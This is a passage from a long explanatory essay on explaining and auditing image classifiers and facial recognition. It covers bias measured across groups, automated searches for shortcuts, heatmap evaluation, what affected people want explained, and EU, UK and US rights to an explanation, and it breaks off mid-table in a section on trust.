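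Auditors also need access to the system, or an owner willing to run the test for them. An outsider could not have audited the Police National Database, and even the regulator depended on the Home Office to pass on the results. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, which might reduce that dependence.

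Finally, someone has to decide what counts as fair, and reasonable measures can disagree. At a threshold of 0.8, the police software found between 98.7% and 99.4% of the people in each ethnic group who were in the database, so it looked fair by that measure but very unfair by its false positives. At 0.9, it looked fair by its false positives but unfair by the share of people it found.

Even with a single error rate, bias can look smaller or larger depending on whether groups are compared by difference or by ratio. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and White volunteers shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but the Black rate rises from about four times the White rate to more than 130 times. A ratio can also look alarming when both rates are tiny. CaraComp cites a comparison in which the most accurate system of March 2025 wrongly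 matched West African women over 65 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Without the rates themselves, a reader can't tell how many people that would affect.

Even a system with the same error rates for every group can give less reliable results for one of them. Suppose a system finds 99% of people who are in a database and returns a wrong candidate for 5% of people who are not, whatever their group. Police run 1,000 searches for each of two groups. In the first group, 800 of the people are in the database, so the system returns 792 correct matches and 10 wrong ones. In the second, only 200 are, so it returns 198 correct matches and 40 wrong ones. About 1% of the matches are wrong for the first group and 17% for the second. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan generalized this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*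 (2016), proving that a risk score cannot meet three common standards of fairness at once except in special cases.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

An audit can only compare groups that someone has labeled, and a classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as snow or a hospital tag, that nobody has labeled. Some newer systems therefore use AI to suggest possible shortcuts and test them.

One is SAIA, which Li and colleagues describe in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). It puts a language model in charge of a cycle of experiments. For the wolf classifier, a cycle might run as follows:

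1. The language model proposes that snow raises the wolf score.
2. It has an image generator make pictures of wolves with and without snow, and runs the classifier on them.
3. It compares the scores and revises the hypothesis, perhaps to "any pale ground".
4. It tests the revised hypothesis on new pictures. If the scores do not come out as predicted, it starts another round.

The last step is the important one because the system accepts a plausible description only if it predicts the classifier's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence on some visual attribute. SAIA's answers improved when it checked and revised its own conclusions. Planted cues are a fair test of the method, but they are cues that somebody could describe. A faint trace of a camera or image compression would be much harder to put into words or draw.

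DEXTER, whose generated pictures produced "dog sled" features without a sled, also uses a language model to write a report on what the classifier seems to respond to, including possible biases. This doesn't require the training images, so it can be used when a company won't release them. However, image generators have learned associations of their own. If the pictures for "nurse" all show women, the cause might be the classifier, the generator or both, so the suspected biases need to be checked on real photographs.

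A simpler method is masking, in which an analyst covers the part of a medical image that a doctor would need and checks whether the model can still make the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues did this with chest X-rays and photographs of the eye in *Mask of Truth* (2024). On one large X-ray collection, networks did better than chance even with the lungs hidden. Networks trained on complete X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Newer networks trained on the same X-rays could learn the same cues from outside the lungs.

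This is strong evidence of a problem, but it doesn't identify the cue. Some features outside the lungs, such as the size of the heart, are also medically relevant. And a mask that follows the outline of the lungs shows their shape, which may itself be a sign of disease.

All three methods test for shortcuts rather than differences between groups. A masking test could show that a network ignores the lungs, but not whether it misses more disease in women than in men.

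### Is testing enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that patients often have more to gain from proof that a system is reliable than from an account of its reasoning. He points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, because trials had shown that they were effective.

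Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They doubt that current methods can explain individual decisions well enough to reassure doctors or patients, partly because the viewer has to guess what a highlighted region means. They recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical systems. By contrast, DeGrave and colleagues, who found the COVID-19 shortcuts, want developers to be required to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients.

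The police case mostly supports testing. Counting errors revealed a disparity that heatmaps highlighting eyes and noses would almost certainly have missed, and the Home Office could choose another algorithm without knowing what was wrong with the first. But London's comparison with drugs holds only if the test conditions resemble real use. Drug trials recruit patients like those who will take the drug, whereas the laboratory tested mostly clear photographs against a database about one-hundredth the size of the real one.

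Testing also leaves the cause of the errors unknown, and an engineer needs to know the cause to repair the system. The Cognitec software might have been trained on too few photographs of Black women, or it might handle some lighting conditions badly. The first problem calls for different training data, and the second for better photographs or image processing. An engineer can't tell from error rates alone which to try. An explanation method could suggest a cause, and the engineer could then change that one thing and count the errors again. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps this way, and on this point the two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

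The harder objection is that an audit's error rate doesn't show whether a particular match is wrong. Suppose a search at a threshold of 0.8 returns a Black woman as a candidate. The audit's figure of 9.9% is not the chance that her match is wrong, because that chance also depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. If half of them are, about 9% of the searches that return a candidate will be false positives. If only a tenth are, about 47% will be. Even if the police knew the right percentage, it would describe a large number of searches and wouldn't show whether hers was a false positive.

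A heatmap would not show her whether this match is wrong either, since a false match can depend on the same facial features as a true one. To find out, someone has to compare the two photographs carefully and establish where she was at the time.

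## What do affected people want explained, and what do engineers want?

When face matching points the police to the wrong woman, an engineer wants to know what went wrong in the system and how to fix it. The officer who received the match wants to know whether to act on it. The woman wants to know why the police suspect her and how to clear her name.

Explanations have at least three audiences: engineers who debug a system, users who act on its predictions, and people affected by the results. These groups can overlap. For example, a birdwatcher whose app names the wrong bird is both a user and an affected person. But affected people usually did not choose the system and cannot inspect it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) finds no agreed account of what makes an explanation good in general, and warns that the explanations people get may not suit their situation.

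### How engineers judge a heatmap

Engineers mostly judge explanations with scores that a computer can calculate. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, want heatmaps to be sparse, stable and faithful. They measure sparsity, meaning how much the heat is concentrated in a few pixels, with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. In a map of four pixels, the index is 0 if they share the heat equally and 0.75 if one pixel has all of it.

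They test stability in two ways. First, they add random noise to the image and measure how similar the new heatmap is to the old one. Second, they compare the change in the heatmap with the change in the classifier's output, because the heatmap should not change much if the output hardly does. They test faithfulness in the standard way, by removing the highest-ranked pixels.

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether a different kind of training would produce better maps. They trained one classifier normally and a second on adversarial examples, which makes it harder to fool. They trained a third like the second, but added a filter that blurs the features in an early layer. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

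| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

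They then asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each heatmap made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for the normal classifiers, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, and 3.14 for those with blurring. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the map from the version with blurring the easiest to understand. One student liked that it "better matches the object", which is a judgement about plausibility.

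The students thus put the least trust in the classifiers that were most accurate on unaltered images, where they beat the others by about ten percentage points. The students could not have known this, since a heatmap does not show how often a classifier is right. The other classifiers resist adversarial examples much better, which might justify some extra trust, but the students couldn't see that either. An engineer who relied on their ratings could choose a less accurate classifier because its heatmaps look cleaner.

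Scores like these help engineers compare many versions of a system quickly. They are less useful to an affected person, who needs to know whether one particular prediction is wrong.

### What users of a bird app wanted

People who use predictions want explanations that help them get better results. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues held interviews in 2022 with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In a survey, the participants were curious about almost everything to do with the app's AI. But when interviewed, half said they wouldn't make much effort to find out more, and one preferred to keep the mystique.

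All 20 wanted practical information. Eight wanted the app to show how confident it was, and others wanted to know when it tends to fail or what kind of photograph works best. Some had already experimented by playing it sounds that didn't come from birds or by removing the location from a recording.

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew mock-up explanations for three of its real identifications, two of them wrong. Fourteen participants preferred prototypes, which matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs, much as birdwatchers do when they teach each other. Participants had mixed opinions of heatmaps, and a common complaint was that they were "just highlighting the bird". They found similar photographs easy to understand but said these did not show which features mattered. Participants also liked named concepts, although one asked whether a weight of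 1.7 was good.

These preferences don't show that prototypes work. In the earlier HIVE experiments, led by the same researcher, people believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Fourteen Merlin users also hoped to learn from explanations how to identify birds themselves, and two warned that people would learn the wrong thing from a convincing explanation of a mistake.

A Merlin user who learns that the app is less accurate on blurred pictures can take a sharper one. People filmed by a shop camera don't have that option, and may not know that a computer has compared their picture with anything.

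### The questions people ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed questions that users might ask about an AI system. They started with the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, added three types of question about the system's data, output and performance, and then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what their users wanted to know. The table applies the resulting nine types to the wolf classifier.

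| Type | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What photographs did it learn from? | Records of the training data |
| Output | What does "67%" mean? | A description of the system |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Test results |
| How | How does it tell wolves from huskies in general? | Simplified rules or the features that matter most overall |
| Why | Why did it label this photograph "wolf"? | A heatmap or similar examples |
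| Why not | Why didn't it say "husky"? | A counterfactual image |
| What if | What would it say if the snow were grass? | Running it on an edited photograph |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to say "husky"? | A counterfactual image |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the label? | Rules that guarantee the label |

Answering the first three types of question doesn't require explaining the model's computation. For instance, *TalkToModel* (2022), a system that answers questions about a model in conversation, summarises the model's errors on test data when a user asks about likely mistakes. Researchers have paid such questions less attention. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) estimated that only about 4% of explanation studies on language software tried to answer questions about what kind of data a system had learned from.

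The designers often ranked "why" questions near the top and questions about performance at the bottom, partly because they doubted that users could understand an accuracy figure. They may have underestimated users, since some Merlin users asked for a confidence display. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects designers' views rather than users'.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 24 people who might be affected by such systems or use them at work, including job-seekers, retired people, job counsellors and care workers. Half considered an Austrian algorithm that predicts whether job-seekers will find work, and half considered a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Each participant could question a researcher about the system for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt it.

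The researchers sorted the questions into 26 types. Liao and colleagues' list already covered most of the half that concerned the system's data and workings, but none of the half that concerned its purpose and use. People asked why anyone wanted to introduce the system, who was responsible for it, how somebody could misuse it, what would happen afterwards and how it would handle a particular case.

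Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it, compared with five of the 12 who considered the employment algorithm.

Neither system classified images, but the employment algorithm is a useful comparison because its calculation was simple. It used logistic regression, which multiplies facts such as age and education by weights and adds the results. People still wanted to know what it was for and who would be accountable for it. They would probably have the same questions about an image classifier that was just as easy to read.

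The answers made participants more confident in their votes, but some struggled to judge how well they understood the system. Some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them, which may be reasonable if that person is competent and acts in their interest.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

People may value an explanation less if providing it makes the system less accurate. Two citizens' juries considered this trade-off in 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear from expert witnesses, discuss the evidence and vote. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

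For each of four decisions, jurors chose among three imaginary systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table combines the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
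|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Offering an offender rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. A patient waiting for a kidney mainly needs to know there is a match. One juror compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came out in.

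Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job, and because a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the system would learn from biased data, and thought an explanation would help people notice and challenge unfair decisions. Some disagreed, arguing that an accurate system might correct the biases of individual officers.

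HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, the organisers' summary, reports that most jurors felt automated decisions need no explanation in situations where people would not usually explain their own. Arrests and accusations of theft normally come with a reason, so by this rule a face match that leads to either should be explained too.

The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the large difference between the medical and other cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, who could speak for the people the decisions affect. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. The recruitment result also varied by jury, with Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing System B.

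The exercise also relied on the assumption that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy. Rudin disputes this, and it is not true of every task. The assumption affects people's answers. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked those doctors to give up any accuracy for it.

In *Enhancing trust and agency*, Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues (2026) held a two-hour focus group in Augsburg, Germany, with 13 people about AI that analyses skin scans for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. Some participants weren't troubled that nobody could follow the AI's reasoning, because they couldn't see what a doctor was thinking either. One admitted to having no idea how accurate their doctor was.

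They did want to know when a doctor was using AI, and to have the chance to learn more about it. Several wanted to be able to refuse it without getting worse care. Others asked what data the system had learned from, and one pointed out that people with darker skin were underrepresented in that data. They mostly used "transparency" to mean honest communication from doctors rather than technical detail.

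Participants also asked whether a doctor who was short of time would simply follow the AI, and whether insurers would pay more for its use. They were more willing to accept AI suggestions about a diagnosis than about treatment, and agreed that a doctor should stay in charge. The thirteen participants were all white volunteers, so they can't represent the public, but their requests resemble those in Schmude and colleagues' interviews.

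### What people learned after a wrong match

In 2023, Florida police arrested Richard Dillon on suspicion of trying to entice a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026), the police's key evidence against his alibi was a software match between an image of the suspect and Dillon's photograph. The authorities later cleared him, and he is now suing. An explanation of how the software compared faces would not have helped Dillon much, because he needed someone to check his alibi, which the police could have done.

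A similar failure in nearby Jacksonville cost a 38-year-old father $45,000 and separated him from his daughter for a time, as Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A judge ordered the authorities to erase the case, but a police report survived. For him, an adequate answer would also have had to cover what happened to the record. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the city's wrongful arrests to police who treated the software's candidate matches as grounds for arrest rather than as leads to investigate.

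Shops may give people even less information. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* (October 2026) describes a man whom staff at a British Home Bargains wrongly accused of shoplifting and ordered to leave. At a Budgens, staff told a woman to leave, saying she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, though she hadn't been there for months. The date was the most useful detail they gave her, because she could dispute it. The article also describes how hard it is for wrongly accused customers to find out who is to blame.

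The people in these cases tried to establish where they had been and who was responsible, rather than which part of their face the software had used. These are press reports about people who challenged a match, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how many people never learn the cause.

People may also have reason to dispute the picture itself. In November 2026, British police inspectors found that some officers had searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces, Bot Mutiny reports. Someone who sees such a picture could object to it without knowing anything about neural networks.

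### One wrong match, explained twice

Suppose a shop camera films a theft. Police run the thief's face through facial recognition software, which returns a custody photograph of a Black woman who had nothing to do with the theft. The similarity score is 0.83, just above the threshold of 0.80.

An engineer would start with those two numbers. A heatmap highlights the eyes and nose, and covering the eyes lowers the score to 0.74, so the eyes affected it. The engineer might also check whether innocent people tend to get higher scores when their pictures are blurred.

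A threshold of 0.85 would have removed this match. In the National Physical Laboratory's audit, that change cut false positives for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches, but also removed about 16 correct matches per 1,000 across all groups. With these figures, the engineer can recommend a new threshold, look for a better algorithm or ask for sharper pictures.

None of this would tell the woman how to clear her name. A more useful explanation for her might read:

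> We compared a picture from a shop camera, taken at 6.40 pm on 3 March, with a photograph that police took of you in 2019. Both pictures are attached. Software found the faces similar, which is a lead, not proof. A trained operator compared the pictures on 5 March and thought they might show the same person. Nobody has yet checked where you were. In tests, about 10 in 100 searches for Black women who were not in the database returned at least one wrong person. This is not the chance that your match is wrong, which we do not know. If this is not you, you can send us anything that shows where you were, such as a receipt or the name of someone who was with you. An officer who has not worked on the case will reply within 14 days. If the match is wrong, we will correct our records and tell everyone who received your name.

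The police might have good reasons to withhold some of this during an investigation, and the law may not entitle her to all of it. But they could write such a letter without understanding how the network works, because the information would come from their own records, from tests and from people.

| What the woman needs to know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which photographs the software compared | The record of the search |
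| When and where the theft happened | The case file |
| Who checked the match, and what else they checked | The case file |
| How often the system errs for people like her | An audit by group |
| Why the police still have her photograph | The database's records and rules |
| Whether the match is wrong | A careful comparison, and evidence of where she was |
| How to contest the match, and what happens to the record | The police force's procedures |

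No current explanation method supplies any of these items. A heatmap could show which parts of the faces raised the score, and a counterfactual image could show how her face would have to differ for the score to fall below 0.80. The counterfactual would be little use to her, because she can't change her face and shouldn't have to. Counterfactuals are more practical for loan applicants, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that they can reveal a threshold the bank wants to keep secret.

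An explanation of the model could still help her indirectly. If a heatmap suggested that the score depended on a similar hat in both pictures, an expert working for her could digitally remove the hat and run the comparison again. A large drop in the score would be a strong argument against the match. The police or the company that makes the software would have to give the expert access to it.

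## What explanation can an affected person demand by law?

The woman whose photograph the software returned by mistake could learn most of what she needs from an honest letter, but no law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States clearly entitles her to all of that information. Her rights depend largely on who used the software and how much of the decision a person made. The most important ruling so far on the right to an explanation came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

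### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

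In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a bad risk. The agency told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her even suggested her credit was very good.

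The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, including which data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation was no excuse for failing to explain it. For credit scoring, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation in words.

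An explanation therefore has to be faithful as well as readable, but the person who receives it may be unable to check this. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over about a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt these disclosures as the standard.

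The ruling did limit the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A face-matching company therefore can't refuse to disclose information just by calling its network confidential, though a judge may learn more about the network than the person it misidentified.

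Suppose a bank's app compares an applicant's selfie with the photograph on their identity card and automatically refuses to open an account because the similarity score is 0.71 and the bank requires 0.80. Sending the applicant the network's 25 million weights would fail the test. A better explanation would identify the two photographs, give the score and the threshold, and add that the same selfie scored 0.84 after the bank brightened it. The applicant would know to try again in better light.

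This explanation still leaves out why the network scored the dark selfie so low. The judgment concerned data that people can name, such as age and address, and doesn't settle how much a company has to explain when the data are pixels.

The GDPR also gives extra protection to face data used to identify people. It allows a fully automated decision based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A shop that automatically barred customers after a face match would often have neither, so a customer's best argument might be that the decision was unlawful, even if the shop explained it well.

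### When a person signs off

The right to know the logic is much weaker if a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR's restrictions apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a shop has a guard look at each match before asking a customer to leave, it can say that the guard decided, even though the software picked out the customer.

A 2023 ruling narrows this gap. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores were used by other companies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice found that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a customer could argue that the face match was itself an automated decision if the guard simply followed the screen.

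The argument is harder to make if the guard says he compared the two faces and agreed with the software. A court would have to decide how much checking was enough, and the customer would have little evidence of what the guard did. A brief check may add little protection, since participants in the HIVE experiments often believed wrong predictions.

The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, so none of this helps someone whom the police wrongly suspect. Those investigations fall under a separate directive, 2016/680, which restricts purely automated decisions. Its right of access covers matters such as what data the police hold, why they hold it and where it came from, but not the logic of the software. National law can limit even this access to protect an investigation.

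### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output, though it need not be fully automated. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

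The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. The list includes systems that identify people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database, sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or infer emotions. It also includes some tools for policing, border control, recruitment and education.

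The right does not cover several image-based uses. The list excludes checks that someone is who they claim to be, like the one in the bank's app, and most medical image classifiers, which the Act regulates under its rules for products such as medical devices. Software that only does a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting images before an officer looks at them, can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not profile people. The Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, so for the police Article 86 mainly concerns searches with recorded images and the permitted exceptions to the ban. Other laws can also restrict the right, for example to keep an investigation secret.

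| Image-based decision in the EU | GDPR right to know the logic | Right under Article 86, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's app automatically rejects a selfie | Yes | No |
| A guard removes a customer after a face match | Only if the guard relied heavily on the match | Probably |
| Police arrest someone after a database search | No | Yes, unless another law restricts it |
| A doctor diagnoses a patient with help from a classifier | Only if the doctor relied heavily on the classifier | Usually no |

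Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not mention Article 86. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027.

In practice, few people are likely to benefit soon. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is wide, because a company can keep selling an unchanged model after the deadline if it lawfully sold a unit before then, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). On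 this reading, a police force that installed a face-matching system in 2025 and never changed it might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until 2030.

The postponed rules include other protections that might matter more to a suspect. One forbids police from making a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a retrospective face search alone. Another requires organisations that use Annex III systems in decisions about people to tell those people, who may otherwise never know to ask for an explanation.

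The Act also doesn't give an affected person the right to demand an audit that compares results across groups. The July 2026 amendment made such audits easier by letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the new provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

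### British rules, old and new

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If the decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Organisations can now make such decisions on more grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including face data used to identify people. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but do not have to follow it.

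The police have similar duties under a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018. They can set these duties aside, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person properly reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable. Searches of the Police National Database probably fall outside these duties because people are supposed to check each match. The inspectorate's criticism of those checks might help a suspect argue that the human involvement was not meaningful. A suspect can also ask for the data the police hold about her, but the police can withhold some of it.

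Equality law offers less direct help. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling put pressure on police to test their systems, but it did not entitle the people they scanned to an explanation.

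The UK has had no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, together with data protection, human rights and equality law. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office set out plans for a dedicated law, including an independent oversight body, but these plans give no one any rights until Parliament enacts them. If the body could inspect the software and its records, it might do more for a wrongly matched person than a right to ask the police about them.

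### An arrest in Kentucky

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but laws in some fields require reasons, for instance when a lender refuses credit. For someone arrested after a wrong face match, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime.

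In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky applied this protection to a face match in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

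The case is at an early stage. The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and found that, for now, the detective does not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether he relied only on the match, as Osorio alleges. Other federal judges don't have to follow the ruling, though lawyers elsewhere will probably cite it. CBS News counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

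The ruling deals with what police must tell a judge, not what they must tell a suspect. Meredith saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective only needed to say that the identification came from face-matching software and what else, if anything, supported it. A police policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities already states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

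Courts will still have to decide what counts as corroboration. A detective's judgment that the two photographs look alike is weak support, because the software searches a large database for similar faces, so even its wrong candidates will often resemble the suspect. A phone record that places the person near the bank would be much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the face.

### Would a heatmap be enough?

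Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considered what explanations of face recognition should achieve before most of these rules existed. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, proposed that a system should:

1. give evidence or a reason for every decision
2. make its explanations understandable to each group of users
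3. describe accurately how it reached the decision, even when the decision is wrong
4. work only under the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, and flag other cases.

These principles were never binding law. The paper that presented them reported finding no significant work on face recognition that addressed even one of them, and noted that researchers had no measures of how accurate an explanation was. It also predicted that people would need different amounts of detail. An officer deciding whether to question someone might need little, a detective seeking an arrest might need more, and a convicted person preparing an appeal might want to examine the smallest details of the match.

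A heatmap easily satisfies the first principle, which does not require the evidence to be correct or even to make sense. The second is harder to satisfy because, as Phillips and Przybocki observed, Grad-CAM leaves the viewer to interpret the highlighted region, and later experiments showed how often viewers misinterpret it. The third principle concerns faithfulness, which nobody can judge from the heatmap alone. A heatmap does not help satisfy the fourth, since software can draw one for a blurred or unsuitable picture as readily as for a good one.

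A heatmap alone would probably also fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet*, although it is concise and the GDPR allows pictures as part of an explanation. The bank's applicant could not learn from highlighted eyes and a nose which photographs the app compared, what score it required or what might have changed the result. The company would also need evidence that the heatmap reflected the procedure "actually applied". The brightened selfie is a better answer because it shows a change that altered the result, which the bank can demonstrate by running the comparison again.

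Under Article 86, a heatmap might illustrate one element of a decision, but the police would still have to explain how much weight they gave the match and what other evidence they had. In Kentucky, a heatmap would not count as corroboration, because it comes from the same comparison as the match and so isn't independent evidence that the police have the right person.

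## Do explanations earn public trust, and is that trust deserved?

People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. When an experiment finds that explanations increased trust, the researchers therefore still have to check whether the system was good enough to justify the increase.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers often follow a 1995 paper on organisations in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, distinguish trust in this sense from trustworthiness and reliance. A bird app is trustworthy if it is competent, whatever its users think of it. A birdwatcher trusts the app if she expects it to be right and accepts the risk that it isn't. She relies on it when she writes its answer in her notebook.

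Kim and colleagues add that if nothing is at stake, a rating on a trust scale measures only confidence. This applies to many online experiments, whose participants lose nothing by believing a wrong prediction.

It also matters whom or what people trust. A user decides whether to believe a particular prediction. Most other people never see the predictions, and instead trust or distrust the hospital, shop or police force that uses the system. The woman whose custody photograph the software wrongly returned never used the software, but she has to depend on the police to handle the match properly.

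People whose average trust matches a system's accuracy may still trust the wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 80 of them right, and a user judges them first without explanations and then with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All predictions accepted | 64 | 80 |
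| Correct judgements | 68 | 68 |

With explanations, the user accepts 80 of 100 predictions from a classifier that is 80% accurate. Although that match looks ideal, she accepts right and wrong predictions at the same 80% rate, so she can no longer tell them apart. She trusts a quarter more predictions than before and makes just as many mistakes.

### Explanations that raised trust

In *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues had 20 people steer a dot past moving enemies in a computer game. A camera filmed their faces, and the game offered a hint when software detected surprise or a negative emotion such as fear. Half of the players watched a five-minute video about which expressions triggered hints, and could look up the facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, behind any emotion the software detected. The software worked out the emotion from these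 movements, so the explanation described a real step in its computation.

| Average per round | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
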